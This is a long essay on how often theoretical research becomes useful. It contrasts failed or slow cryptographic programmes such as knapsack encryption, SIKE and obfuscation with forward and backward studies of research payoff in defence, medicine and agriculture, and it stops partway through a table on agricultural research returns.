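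Some of the labels are debatable. Stokes's questions are about motives, and the best record of a researcher's motives is often a paper's introduction, written to persuade editors that the work mattered. Researchers and their sponsors can also want different things. The US National Science Foundation, which supports basic research, helped fund both Diffie and Hellman's paper and RSA, so both can fairly be cited in defense of basic research, though not of *useless* research.

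RSA and zero-knowledge proofs were developed with uses in mind, but the practical benefits came slowly. About 18 years passed between RSA and the first wave of online shopping, and 31 between the definition of zero-knowledge proofs and Zcash.

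## Theoretical programmes that did not pay off

In the same decades as RSA and zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographers also produced theory that failed, and some of it came from the same people. These failures are the fairest comparison for the famous successes, because a funder at the time would have struggled to tell the two groups apart. They are also easy to find, because breaking a colleague's system is a publishable result.

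A programme that misses its aim can end in several ways. Someone may refute it by showing that its central claim is false or its system insecure. It may be sound but unused, or it may turn out useful for a purpose its founders did not have in mind. For some programmes, it is too early to say.

### Knapsack encryption

Merkle and Hellman's system, which Shamir broke in 1982, hides a message in a sum. In a list such as 2, 3, 7 and 15, each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, so it is easy to find which of them add up to a given total. A total of 24 must include 15, the remaining 9 must include 7, and that leaves 2.

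The recipient keeps the list 2, 3, 7, 15 secret. She multiplies each number by 10, takes the remainder after dividing by 31, and publishes the list 20, 30, 8, 26. To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth published numbers and transmits the sum, 54. The recipient multiplies 54 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and takes the remainder after dividing by 31. She gets 24, which is 2 + 7 + 15, so the message is 1011.

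An eavesdropper sees the total, 54, and a list of numbers with no obvious pattern. With 100 numbers, the best general method for finding which ones make up the total needed around 2<sup>50</sup> steps. Odlyzko recalls in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that the knapsack system could run more than 100 times faster than RSA. It also seemed to have better theoretical support, because the general problem is NP-complete. A fast method for every case would therefore give fast methods for a huge family of problems that people have failed to solve quickly for decades.

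But that argument applies only to the hardest cases, and a disguised easy list need not be one of them. Shamir realised that an attacker can use any multiplier and divisor that turn the public list back into an easy one, not just the recipient's own pair, and that there are infinitely many such pairs. Other researchers soon broke the versions that repeated the disguise several times. Odlyzko described one attractive system that had not been broken, Chor–Rivest, but Serge Vaudenay broke it at its recommended settings in 1998.

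The work was still useful because attackers learned to use algorithms that find short vectors in lattices, and cryptographers now use descendants of those algorithms to estimate how hard ML-KEM is to break.

### SIKE

SIKE was a candidate for the new cryptographic standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It relied on isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another, and its main attraction was its small keys. Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, date the underlying method to 2011 and note that SIKE reached the fourth round of the US standards agency's competition on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Doge Protocol (2022) reported on the agency's public forum, in a post titled *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, that Castryck and Decru had broken it.

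Castryck and Decru's program needed about an hour on a single processor core to break the smallest version of SIKE. Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the largest version took about 20 hours and Microsoft's $50,000 challenge took under five minutes.

SIKE's users had to publish where their secret map sent certain points on the curve. Cryptographers knew this gave away extra information, but for eleven years nobody found a way to exploit it against the recommended settings. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* reports that Castryck and Decru did so with a theorem Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. An advocate of pure theory could fairly cite Kani's theorem as a precedent, since it stopped an insecure system from becoming a standard. SQIsign's designers have since used the same theorem to make their newer isogeny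 system for digital signatures faster.

### Multilinear maps

Antoine Joux showed in 2000 that pairings extend Diffie and Hellman's key exchange from two people to three, with each person still sending only one message. Dan Boneh and Alice Silverberg then asked for a multilinear map, which would extend the exchange to any number of people. Cheon, in *Multilinear Maps and their Cryptanalysis*, says it took ten years to find a plausible candidate. Two more candidates followed, the last in 2015.

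All three candidates hide numbers under random noise. Users can add and multiply the hidden numbers, and a public test shows whether a result is zero. Whenever it is, the test also gives an exact equation involving the secrets, and an attacker who collects enough of these equations can solve them. One candidate's designers published a repair in 2015, and two teams broke the repair within months.

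In October 2015, after an attack on the newest candidate, Bernstein asked whether any proposal remained unbroken (*end of the last multilinear map?*, 2015). Chris Peikert replied that key agreement had been broken for every candidate. Many schemes that used the maps to hide the workings of a program were still unbroken because they did not directly publish encodings of zero. Four months later, Bernstein shared news of the first fast attack on some of those schemes.

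The maps failed at their original purpose, but they led to the first serious proposal, in 2013, for hiding the workings of any program. *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap from PSE, a research team backed by the Ethereum Foundation, still uses the hidden-number format from the 2015 map.

### Anonymous cash

David Chaum's electronic cash is a clear case of sound theory that people did not want. In the 1980s he proposed that a bank use his blind signatures to issue digital coins it could not trace. Anyone who spent a coin twice would reveal their identity. His company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998, although nobody had broken the method.

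Activists known as cypherpunks hoped that such tools would weaken governments. Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1*, attributed the tools' failure mainly to low demand, since democratic governments more or less have the consent of the governed. Chaum's scheme also needed many people to switch together.

In the early 1980s Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing anything else, and researchers went on to design private versions of voting, health records and much more. Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2*, concluded that these tools had "largely failed to find their way into practice". He blamed the difficulty of turning the protocols into safe software, the money companies make by reusing personal data, and an assumption in many protocols that users distrust their service provider. He rejected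 the usual explanations, that nobody wants privacy and that the methods are too slow. None of the three causes he named is a mathematical flaw, so mathematicians could have approved every proposal and still been wrong about its usefulness.

Some of this has changed since 2013. In 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of a billion users. It hid almost all of the key management from them, which Narayanan had said was essential for consumer devices. In 2022 Apple started using Chaum's blind signatures to let iPhones show websites that a real device is visiting without identifying it. Narayanan also wrote that Bitcoin had had "essentially no societal impact". By 2021 all bitcoins together were worth over a trillion dollars, though Bitcoin is neither anonymous nor built on Chaum's method.

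### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can see how it works. A company could then give out a program containing a secret key, and people could use the key only as the program allows. In 2001 theorists proved that no method can do this perfectly for every program. Researchers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

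In *Obfuscation* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes the effort that followed as a twenty-year project with many failed attempts. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve obfuscation using assumptions that most cryptographers trust. The programme has succeeded as theory, but nobody can use the result. Buterin puts the running time above λ<sup>10</sup>, where λ is a measure of security usually set at 100 or more. That makes at least 10<sup>20</sup> steps, or over 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. In a later post, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he says a full estimate would exceed the lifetime of the universe.

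Researchers have made enormous progress on parts of the problem. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, estimate that their method makes one slow stage at least 2<sup>118</sup> times faster. But that stage now takes a negligible share of the total time, so speeding it up further would not help, and they still call obfuscation "far from practical". Their method also relies on newer and less tested assumptions. A more radical approach repeatedly swaps small pieces of a program for equivalent ones until the original is unrecognisable. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls this "a wild and risky bet" that follows many failed attempts to hide keys inside software.

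A quantum computer could also break the 2020 construction. *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026) quotes Yuval Ishai, who helped organise a July 2026 workshop on the subject, as saying that "the jury's still out" on whether a version that resists quantum computers can be built from equally good assumptions.

Optimists about obfuscation point to earlier theories that became fast. Buterin compares obfuscation with succinct proofs in 2010, six years before Zcash launched. Schneier's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) compares it with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data and which he thought was only just becoming practical after decades of work. Apple put a form of homomorphic encryption into iPhones in 2024. But both comparisons are with survivors, and leave out the methods that stayed too slow to use.

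### Vortex atoms and catastrophe theory

The vortex theory of the atom is a famous failure in physics that left useful mathematics behind. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz proved that a vortex in a frictionless fluid lasts forever. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were vortex rings in the ether, the fluid that physicists then believed filled all space. This would explain why atoms are permanent, and different knots in the rings might account for the different chemical elements. Thomson's friend Peter Guthrie Tait began to list the possible knots.

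The vortex theory of the atom never gave a convincing account of gravity or of the light that each element emits, and Thomson could not prove that the vortex rings were stable. He had lost faith in the theory by the 1890s. Tait's tables of knots, however, became an early part of knot theory, which biologists used a century later to work out how enzymes cut and rejoin tangled DNA.

Little of that benefit depended on the theory of vortex atoms. Gauss and his student Johann Listing had already written about links and knots, and topologists in the early twentieth century had their own reasons to study them. Those topologists would probably have compiled tables like Tait's long before biologists needed knot theory.

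Catastrophe theory became fashionable in the 1970s. René Thom studied systems that always settle at the lowest point of a smooth curve or surface, such as a ball resting in a valley. He showed that if at most four outside factors control such a system, its sudden jumps generally take one of seven standard forms.

In a simple example, the system's state *x* satisfies *x*<sup>3</sup> − 3*x* = *b*, and *b* slowly rises from −3. The state rises gradually to −1 as *b* reaches 2, and then jumps to 2. If *b* then falls, the state does not jump back until *b* reaches −2, when it drops from 1 to −2.

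Christopher Zeeman applied catastrophe theory to dogs choosing between attack and flight, to stock market crashes and to prison riots. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann criticised these models in *Nature*. Social scientists had no good way to measure many of the factors, and little reason to believe that a prison settles into a state that minimises some quantity, as the models assumed. Most of these applications faded, but nobody refuted Thom's theorem. Michael Berry and other physicists used it to explain the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool, where its assumptions hold.

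### Judging too early

Number theory would have looked like a failure in 1940, as would quaternions in 1950. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a programme can look successful shortly before it collapses.

| Programme | How it looked earlier | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 1940: sound but unused | Widely used |
| Vortex atoms | 1870s: a leading theory of matter | Refuted; knot theory useful elsewhere |
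| Knapsack encryption | 1978: a fast rival to RSA | Refuted; the attacks useful elsewhere |
| Blind signatures for cash | 1998: sound but unused | Useful elsewhere |
| Multilinear maps | 2014: a new foundation for cryptography | Refuted for key agreement; partly useful elsewhere |
| SIKE | Early July 2022: close to becoming a standard | Refuted |
| Obfuscation | 2015: speculative | Proved possible; too early to say |

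The delay before a programme becomes useful can distort a count badly. Suppose that 10% of programmes will eventually become useful, and that each year 2.5% of the remaining programmes in that group become useful, which makes the average wait 40 years. Someone who checks after 20 years will find that 4.0% of all programmes have been useful. The figure will be 6.4% after 40 years and 8.7% after 80.

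Correcting for this is difficult because it requires knowing how long theories take to be applied, and a researcher can measure only the waits that have ended. In the 20-year check, the average wait among the successes will be about ten years, a quarter of the true figure. A researcher who accepted that average would conclude that theories are applied quickly or not at all.

A researcher can keep later uses from changing the verdict by asking a narrower question, such as whether a programme found a use within 20 years. Number theory as it stood in 1940 fails that test, even though the RSA cryptosystem, invented in 1977, relies on it.

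### Counting cryptographic theory

The cases above cannot provide a base rate either. People remember SIKE and vortex atoms because they once looked promising, so a list of notable failures is as selective as a list of successes. Most unused theory probably goes unnoticed, in papers that nobody has tried to refute.

There is no well-known count of how many papers in cryptography or theoretical computer science led to something people use. Narayanan reported 21,600 search results for the phrase "privacy preserving", which gives an idea of the volume of work but not of how many schemes were proposed or found users. *iO state of the art*, a web page that lists obfuscation proposals, multilinear maps and the attacks on them, would be a good starting point for a count in one small field because it includes broken schemes.

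The closest thing to a forward study is the competition that SIKE lost. The US standards agency accepted 69 complete entries in 2017 and had chosen five by March 2025, a success rate of 7%. But the agency wanted only a few standards, so more entries would have lowered the rate regardless of their quality. The entries were also finished designs rather than theory.

In ten weeks, one person could estimate how often cryptography papers find a use. They would list every paper from the main cryptography conferences in, say, 1985, 1995 and 2005, and draw 200 at random before looking at what became of them. They would then spend two hours on each paper, checking whether its method appears in a web browser, phone, payment system or other widely used product, and whether a method in use relies on it for its design or its proof of security. Recording the date of first use would allow comparisons after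 10 and 20 years. If 10 of the 200 papers had found a use, the rate among all the papers would probably lie between about 3% and 9%.

Estimating the counterfactual payoff of each success would be harder. The sample would also leave out papers that the conferences rejected, so the count itself would be subject to survivorship bias.

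## How often research finds a use

Nobody has counted how often research finds a use in cryptography, but since the 1960s researchers have made similar counts for weapons, medicines and patents. Their results range from about 1% to 80%, mostly because they counted in different ways.

Some studies of how often research finds a use trace successful products back to the research behind them, and others follow research forward to see what comes of it. Only forward studies can produce a base rate, because backward tracing misses research that led nowhere. Many of the best-known figures nonetheless come from backward tracing, and they contradict each other.

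### Two studies of the 1960s

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to learn what it had gained from two decades of spending on research. Teams of specialists examined 20 recent weapons and other systems, among them the Minuteman missile, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. They compared each with the system it replaced and looked for the new knowledge that had made it better. They traced that knowledge to "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. They identified 710 events, according to the department's final report, *Project Hindsight* (1969).

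Sherwin and Isenson, who helped run the study, had already published its main results in *Science* in 1967. Nearly 95% of the 710 events were responses to a recognised defence need. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to support basic research, paid for a study that reached the opposite conclusion. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined the origins of the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, ferrites (magnetic ceramics used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them). It classed about 70% of the events in these histories as non-mission research, done to understand something without special regard for its use.

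Critics blamed Hindsight's result on its time limit. It considered only work done since the Second World War, a period of roughly 20 years. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and its history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895.

The 20-year window explains only part of the gap between Hindsight and TRACES. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already happened 20 years before the innovation. Out of every 100 events, about 70 were non-mission, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development. Counting only the last 20 years would leave about 21 non-mission events, 12 mission-oriented ones and at most 10 from development. Non-mission research would still make up about half of the total, compared with 0.3% in Hindsight.

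Much of the remaining gap probably comes from definitions. Hindsight defined "undirected" research as work that was not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission, so a physicist's work could count as directed if she followed her own curiosity within a Navy programme. The TRACES teams each sorted their own events under less detailed rules, and could class the creation of a new material as non-mission research where a Hindsight team would have called it technology. The choice of products also matters. Scientists did most of the work behind the electron microscope and matrix isolation, which is unsurprising because they wanted these tools for their own research.

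RSA shows how much these choices can change the answer, even between accurate accounts of the same history. A Hindsight team tracing RSA back 20 years from 1977 would have found Diffie and Hellman's paper and perhaps Merkle's puzzles, both responses to a practical problem, but little or no pure number theory, because the theorems RSA needed were already in the textbooks. A TRACES team would have gone back to Euler and Fermat, and might well have attributed most of the events to curiosity.

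Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought such science mostly entered technology in a compressed form, as well-established general theory or as the contents of handbooks, textbooks and university courses. In the final report, the Department of Defense went further and said that the study had not examined the role of basic science at all. People who quote the 0.3% as a measure of pure science's usefulness are using it in a way its producers ruled out.

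Counting events also gives every event the same weight. The invention of the transistor and a small improvement to a mine each count as one or a few events out of 710. The final report does single out four bodies of scientific work that many of the systems relied on: transistors, rocket propulsion, inertial guidance, and the theory of information and filters. Information theory is the most mathematical of the four. But according to the report, the people who guided this work were acutely aware of design engineers' problems, so most of the work was use-inspired.

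Hindsight provides something close to a denominator, because it compares the events with what people spent. Between 1945 and 1963 the Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other government agencies spent about $7 billion. The Department's money paid for more than 85% of the events, or about 60 events per $1 billion, compared with 15 per $1 billion for everyone else. So research with a military purpose was roughly four times as likely, per dollar, to end up in a weapon. But the rest of the money may have produced useful civilian products, which the Hindsight teams did not look for.

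### Heart surgery and newborn babies

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps (1976) applied backward tracing to medicine. They began with ten great advances in treating diseases of the heart and lungs, such as open-heart surgery, and selected the articles they judged essential to each. They reported that 41% of these articles had no clinical aim at the time and that 62% came from basic research.

If 62% of the articles were basic and only 41% had no clinical aim, then at least 21% were both basic and aimed at a clinical problem. Stokes would have called those use-inspired. Advocates who cite the 62% in support of research with no use in view should cite the 41% instead.

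In *From Bedside to Bench* (2003), Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study because support for basic research had grown in the leading industrial countries since its publication. They concluded that the method, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid, then devised their own and applied it to the intensive care of newborn babies. They polled experts to choose five of the most important advances and searched publication databases for the papers behind them. *Basic research and health* (2003), the journal version, reported that between 2% and 21% of this research was basic, with a time lag of about 17 years.

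The two studies covered different fields and sorted articles differently. Comroe and Dripps used their own and their consultants' reading of each article, and counted work as basic if it tried to explain a mechanism. Grant and colleagues used the databases to sort articles. Their method is easier to check, but it is not obviously better at identifying basic research than the judgment of two experienced doctors.

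Depending on the study, basic research supplied 0.3%, 2–21%, 62% or 70% of the work behind successful products. Even if everyone agreed on one of these figures, a funder could not tell from it how often basic research succeeds, because a field could supply 70% of the steps behind every useful product while 99% of its papers contributed to none.

### Following promises forward

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) followed research forward, whereas earlier studies had traced uses back to the research behind them. It searched six major basic-science journals for articles published from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, found 101, and followed each one until October 2002.

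By then, 27 of the 101 technologies had reached at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment. For 19 of them, at least one trial had a favourable result. Five were licensed for clinical use, and only one of those was used extensively for its licensed purpose. The success rate is 27%, 19%, 5% or 1%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as success. Because the sample is small, five successes are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and one success is compatible with almost any rate up to 5%.

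Unlike most research, these papers had appeared in leading journals and their authors already had a treatment in mind, so the rate for all basic biology is probably lower. But the researchers counted only the kind of use promised in each paper. If a failed drug had led to a better laboratory test, they would have recorded a failure. Flexner and Rowlett cared most about unplanned uses, which this design mostly misses.

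*How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (Waters and Prasad, 2021) examined 88 papers from 1999 to 2009 that contained a phrase such as "breakthrough" or "highly promising" and described a cancer therapy that had not yet been through a randomised trial. After a median of 15 years, doctors had adopted the treatments in 17 of the papers (19%). Only eight papers (9%) described a treatment that helped patients live longer, and the median gain was 2.8 months.

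The 19% is a generous estimate. Several of the 88 papers described the same treatment, so together they made only 70 distinct claims, of which 12 (17%) succeeded. For five of the 17 successful papers, regulators approved the treatment less than a year after publication, so the work was already nearly finished. One of the five is an unsigned newsletter item about a vaccine close to approval. Without these five, the rate is 12 out of 83, or 14%. Some of the matches between papers and treatments are also loose. For example, the researchers credited a paper on immunotherapy for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, with the adoption of bevacizumab, a drug that works mainly by cutting off a tumour's blood supply.

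### Following everything forward

*Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) covers every paper from 1995 in PubMed, the main database of medical research, rather than only papers that promise a breakthrough, which are an unusual group. Within 20 years, clinical trials or treatment guidelines had cited 25% of the 1995 papers. Among the roughly four-fifths that were ever cited, the figure was 30%.

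The rate depended heavily on the subject. It was 30.4% for papers purely about humans and 14.1% for papers that did not deal with humans at all, which the researchers call fundamental.

A single citation in a trial is a low standard, and the researchers describe most such citations as attempts that do not themselves improve anyone's health. To check whether the standard was still too high for transformative science, they looked at the discoveries that won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine between 1995 and 2018. Clinical articles had cited the founding papers of all of them except the work on circadian rhythms, the body's daily clock. But several of these papers had only one such citation, so the measure barely distinguishes a discovery that changed biology from an obscure paper that one trial happened to mention.

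Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) examined over 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 8% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 31% produced a paper that a patent later cited. But fewer than 1% led directly to a patent on a marketed drug, and about 5% produced a paper that such a patent cited.

Project Retrosight, led by the research institute RAND Europe, used a much smaller sample but examined each case more closely. Its researchers drew a stratified random sample of 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke, awarded around 1990 by funders in Australia, Canada and the UK, and traced the results of each over 15 to 20 years. Clinical research did more than basic research for treatment and health policy, but less for knowledge and the training of researchers. The amount of knowledge a grant produced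 was not correlated with its wider benefits. A sample of 29 is too small to give a useful success rate, but because the researchers chose the grants at random, failures had the same chance of selection as successes.

### Whether anyone could have guessed

Defenders of pure theory say that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful, but the forward studies suggest that in medicine people can to some extent.

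Links with industry were the best predictor of clinical testing among the 101 promising papers. Clinical testing came about eight times as fast if an author worked for a company. In the cancer study, doctors adopted the treatments in five of the 11 papers that reported industry funding and in six of the 59 that did not. This shows that somebody could pick out the better prospects, and companies had a financial reason to try. It does not show that their money made the difference, because companies prefer to back work that is already close to a use.

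Hutchins and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a clinical article would eventually cite a paper, using the paper's subject matter and its first two years of citations. The program was right 84% of the time, but most papers never receive a clinical citation, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for about 75% of the 1995 papers. A fairer test is to pair a paper that a clinical article cited with one that none did, and have the program pick out the cited one. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a separate set of papers that expert reviewers had rated for clinical impact, the program ordered such pairs correctly 85% of the time, and the experts' ratings did so 64% of the time.

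So the experts had modest skill, roughly as assumed in the earlier example of experts picking out a tenth of all programmes. But both the program and the reviewers assessed papers that already existed. A funder has the harder task of choosing before anyone has written the paper.

Basic research also did worse on some measures than on others. Li and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how basic a grant was and the chance that a patent would cite the resulting work. However, papers that dealt with humans were twice as likely as fundamental ones to reach a clinical article. One explanation is that a patent can cover a molecule or a laboratory method, while a clinical trial needs patients.

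In medicine, funders can also tell early when a technology is likely to fail. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a promising technology with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to have one later. Mathematics has no such cut-off, and quaternions and Galois's finite number systems both found practical uses long after they were introduced.

### From theorems to patents

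None of these studies provides much evidence about theory. The best evidence comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017), who linked 32 million papers published between 1945 and 2013 to nearly five million US patents.

They counted citation steps along the shortest chain between a paper and a patent, much as Watzinger and colleagues did. Suppose a patent on a modem cites a paper on error correction, which cites a paper on finite number systems. The paper on error correction is one step from the patent, and the paper on number systems is two. A paper with no chain to any patent counts as unconnected.

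Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) reports that 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a patent. Jones said he would not have expected the figure to be that high. The result is much weaker support for basic research than most people would think, for several reasons.

The 80% figure excludes papers that nobody has cited. If a fifth of papers go uncited, as in the medical data, and none of them connects to a patent, the rate for all papers falls to 64%.

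A patent that cites a paper doesn't show that the research found a use, because many patents never become products, and applicants often cite earlier work to show how their invention differs from it. A citation in a paper doesn't show that the author needed the earlier work either. When Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) asked researchers about papers they had cited, the researchers said more than half had had little influence on them. If each link in a chain of citations independently has an even chance of marking a real influence, the chance that every link is real is one in four for a chain of two links and one in 32 for a chain of five. Most papers have several chains, so the chance that at least one of them is real is higher.

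Long chains also make a connection almost inevitable in fields where people cite each other a lot. If ten later papers cite each paper, a paper has about 10,000 descendants four steps away. Even if patents cite only one paper in 1,000, the chance that they cite none of those 10,000 is less than one in 10,000. In practice the descendants overlap, which makes the true chance larger, but a rate of 80% may reflect how densely scientists cite as much as how useful their work is.

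Even on this generous measure, only about 38% of mathematics papers connect to a patent, at an average distance of about five citation steps. For the category "computer science theory and methods", the rate is about 46% and the average distance about 2.5 steps. Part of the gap between mathematics and other sciences arises because mathematicians cite fewer papers than biologists do, and their citation chains end sooner.

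These figures are a rough test of Gowers's claim to his imaginary finance minister that mathematics is too interconnected for anyone to cut the useless parts safely. If the strongest version of that claim were true, most mathematics papers would have some route to a practical application, but about 62% had no route to a patent through citations by 2015. This is evidence against the claim, though not decisive, because some of the papers were only two years old, patents are not the only sign of use, and mathematicians often use a well-known result without citing the person who proved it.

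Jones also said that discoveries find a use "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". According to Kellogg Insight, about six years passed on average between a paper and a patent that cited it directly, and indirect links typically formed within 20 years. But these figures include only links that had formed by 2015, so they understate the true waits, probably most of all for mathematics.

The evidence on quality gives more support to komponisto's view that researchers' own interests are a good guide to usefulness. Papers that patents cited directly were four times as likely as others to be among the most cited in their field. This also fits Stokes's picture of Pasteur. It is hard to reconcile with Retrosight, where knowledge and wider benefits were unrelated, but Retrosight had only 29 cases. Inventors may also be more likely to come across famous papers, which could explain the patent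 result.

### Why the rates run from 1% to 80%

| What the researchers followed | What they counted as success | Time allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited papers in all sciences, 1945–2013 | Any chain of citations to a patent | 2 to 70 years | 80% |
| Computer science theory and methods papers | The same | The same | 46% |
| Mathematics papers | The same | The same | 38% |
| NIH grants, 1980–2007 | A paper that a patent cites | Varies | 31% |
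| The same grants | A paper that a patent on a marketed drug cites | Varies | 5% |
| All medical papers from 1995 | A citation in a trial or guideline | 20 years | 25% |
| 88 "breakthrough" cancer papers | Adoption by doctors | Median 15 years | 19% |
| The same papers | Longer survival for patients | Median 15 years | 9% |
| 101 papers promising a therapy | Any randomised trial | 19 to 23 years | 27% |
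| The same papers | A licence for clinical use | 19 to 23 years | 5% |
| The same papers | Extensive use | 19 to 23 years | 1% |

The success rate depends largely on how success is defined. For the same 101 promising papers over the same period, it is 27% under one definition and 1% under another. Without saying anything false, an advocate can get a high rate by counting citations, and a sceptic can get a low one by counting widespread use.

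The success rate of research also depends on whether it is measured per paper or per programme. Suppose each paper has a 2% chance of finding a use and a research programme produces 50 papers. If the papers succeed or fail independently, the programme has a 64% chance of at least one success. Real papers within a programme tend to succeed or fail together, so the programme's chance would be lower than 64%, but still well above 2%. Hardy's list of useless subjects now looks like a list of successes for the same reason, since it named whole fields.

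The length of follow-up matters least in the medical studies, because treatments that succeed tend to do so fairly early. In the cancer study, the median wait among the successes was 4.4 years and the longest was 12.1 years. Follow-up length would matter far more in a study that tracked mathematical results forward in time.

### Which figures bear on theory

The medical rates are the most careful estimates, but medicine differs from pure theory. A treatment has to be safe and work in human bodies, and a company has to pay for trials. A theorem faces none of these obstacles, but it can fail to find a use for reasons that medicine mostly lacks, for example because it solves a different problem from the one engineers have. There is no good reason to expect the two success rates to be equal.

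The rates of 38% and 46% cover theoretical work, but they measure citation chains, not uses. They are better read as upper limits on use than as estimates of it, at least for papers whose influence leaves a trail of citations. The category of computer science theory and methods also includes a good deal of practical work on programming and parallel computing, so its rate is probably too high for the kind of theory that led to zero-knowledge proofs.

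The NIH grants allow a rough guess at how often theory finds a real use. About 31% of the grants were linked to a patent and about 5% to a patent on a marketed drug, so about one in six grants with a patent link had a link to a drug. If the same proportion held for theory, about 6% of mathematics papers and 8% of computer science theory papers would be linked to a product. Both figures are a little too high because they leave out uncited papers. The NIH links are also single citations, while the links from mathematics run through about five, so a fair comparison would give a lower figure still. But patents miss much of the software that relies on theory, particularly in cryptography, where designers often publish their methods for anyone to use. A few per cent of papers seems a reasonable guess, though the true figure may be several times higher or lower.

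That rate would include any use, however small, so it would not show how often research leads to something on the scale of RSA. It also would not show whether engineers would have managed without the paper, because the forward studies here all count uses that followed the research without estimating how many would have come anyway.

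## What basic research returns when failures are counted

Funders need to know what the uses of research are worth, as well as how often research finds one. Since the 1950s economists have tried to estimate the social return on research, meaning its benefit to everyone compared with its cost. Most of their estimates are high, but some cover only research that had already succeeded, while others include spending on failures.

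### Hybrid corn

In *Research Costs and Social Returns* (1958), the economist Zvi Griliches made one of the first estimates of the return on research. He compared the benefits of hybrid corn, which is grown from seed made by crossing inbred lines, with public and private spending on hybrid corn research. Diamond (2004), in *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*, gives the result as 40% a year. *A Meta-Analysis of Rates of Return to Agricultural R&D* (Alston, Chan-Kang and colleagues, 2000) lists 37% for corn and 20% for sorghum, a less famous crop that Griliches also studied.

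Hybrid corn was already a known success by 1958. The 40% return compares its benefits only with the cost of research on hybrid corn. It leaves out the cost of other ideas that plant breeders tried and dropped in the same decades, though hybrid corn's benefits were large enough to cover many such failures.

A pound that grows at 40% a year becomes £837 after 20 years. If a funder had paid for 100 equally expensive lines of research and only hybrid corn had paid off, 20 years later, the funder would have got back £8.37 for each pound, or about 11% a year. With ten lines the return would have been 25% a year, and with 1,000 the funder would have lost money. So the precedent supports funding research of this kind if at least one line in a few hundred does as well as hybrid corn, and Griliches's figure cannot show whether one does.

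The gain from hybrid corn is also uncertain. *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, published in Monthly Review, criticizes scholars for treating hybrid corn as a prime example of what curiosity-driven research can do. It accepts one careful series of tests in Iowa, which found yield gains of 7% to 11%, but found no trace of the experiments behind larger claims. Researchers worked only on hybrids from 1921, so nobody knows how much ordinary breeding would have improved corn. Monthly Review is a socialist magazine critical of agribusiness, but this is a fair point. If ordinary breeding would have achieved half the gain, the 40% in the example above falls to 35%.

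Griliches later estimated the effect of agricultural research as a whole, rather than of a single success. His 1964 study of American farming included all government spending on research and on extension, the service that teaches farmers to use the results. He attributed about a third of the growth in farm productivity between 1949 and 1959 to that spending.

### How much the choice of projects adds

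Economists have since published hundreds of studies like the one on hybrid corn. Alston and colleagues collected 292, containing 1,886 estimates of the annual return. After they set aside two estimates above 450,000%, the average was 81% and the median 44%. They then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a study raised or lowered the reported return, holding the other features constant. One feature was whether the economists had evaluated a single project or something broader, such as a whole research programme.

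If economists tend to pick impressive projects, evaluations of whole programmes should show lower returns than evaluations of single projects, because a programme's costs include its failures. *Research Returns Redux* (Alston, Marra and colleagues, 1998), an earlier version of the analysis, reported such a gap, and it was much larger in the 2000 report. The table shows the gap in percentage points a year.

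| What the economists evaluated | 1998, without the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates | 1998, without estimates above 500% | 2000 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One research programme | 18 lower | 28 lower | 41 lower |
| One institution | 3 lower | 12 lower | 69 lower |
| Several institutions | 14 lower | 25 lower | 53 lower |

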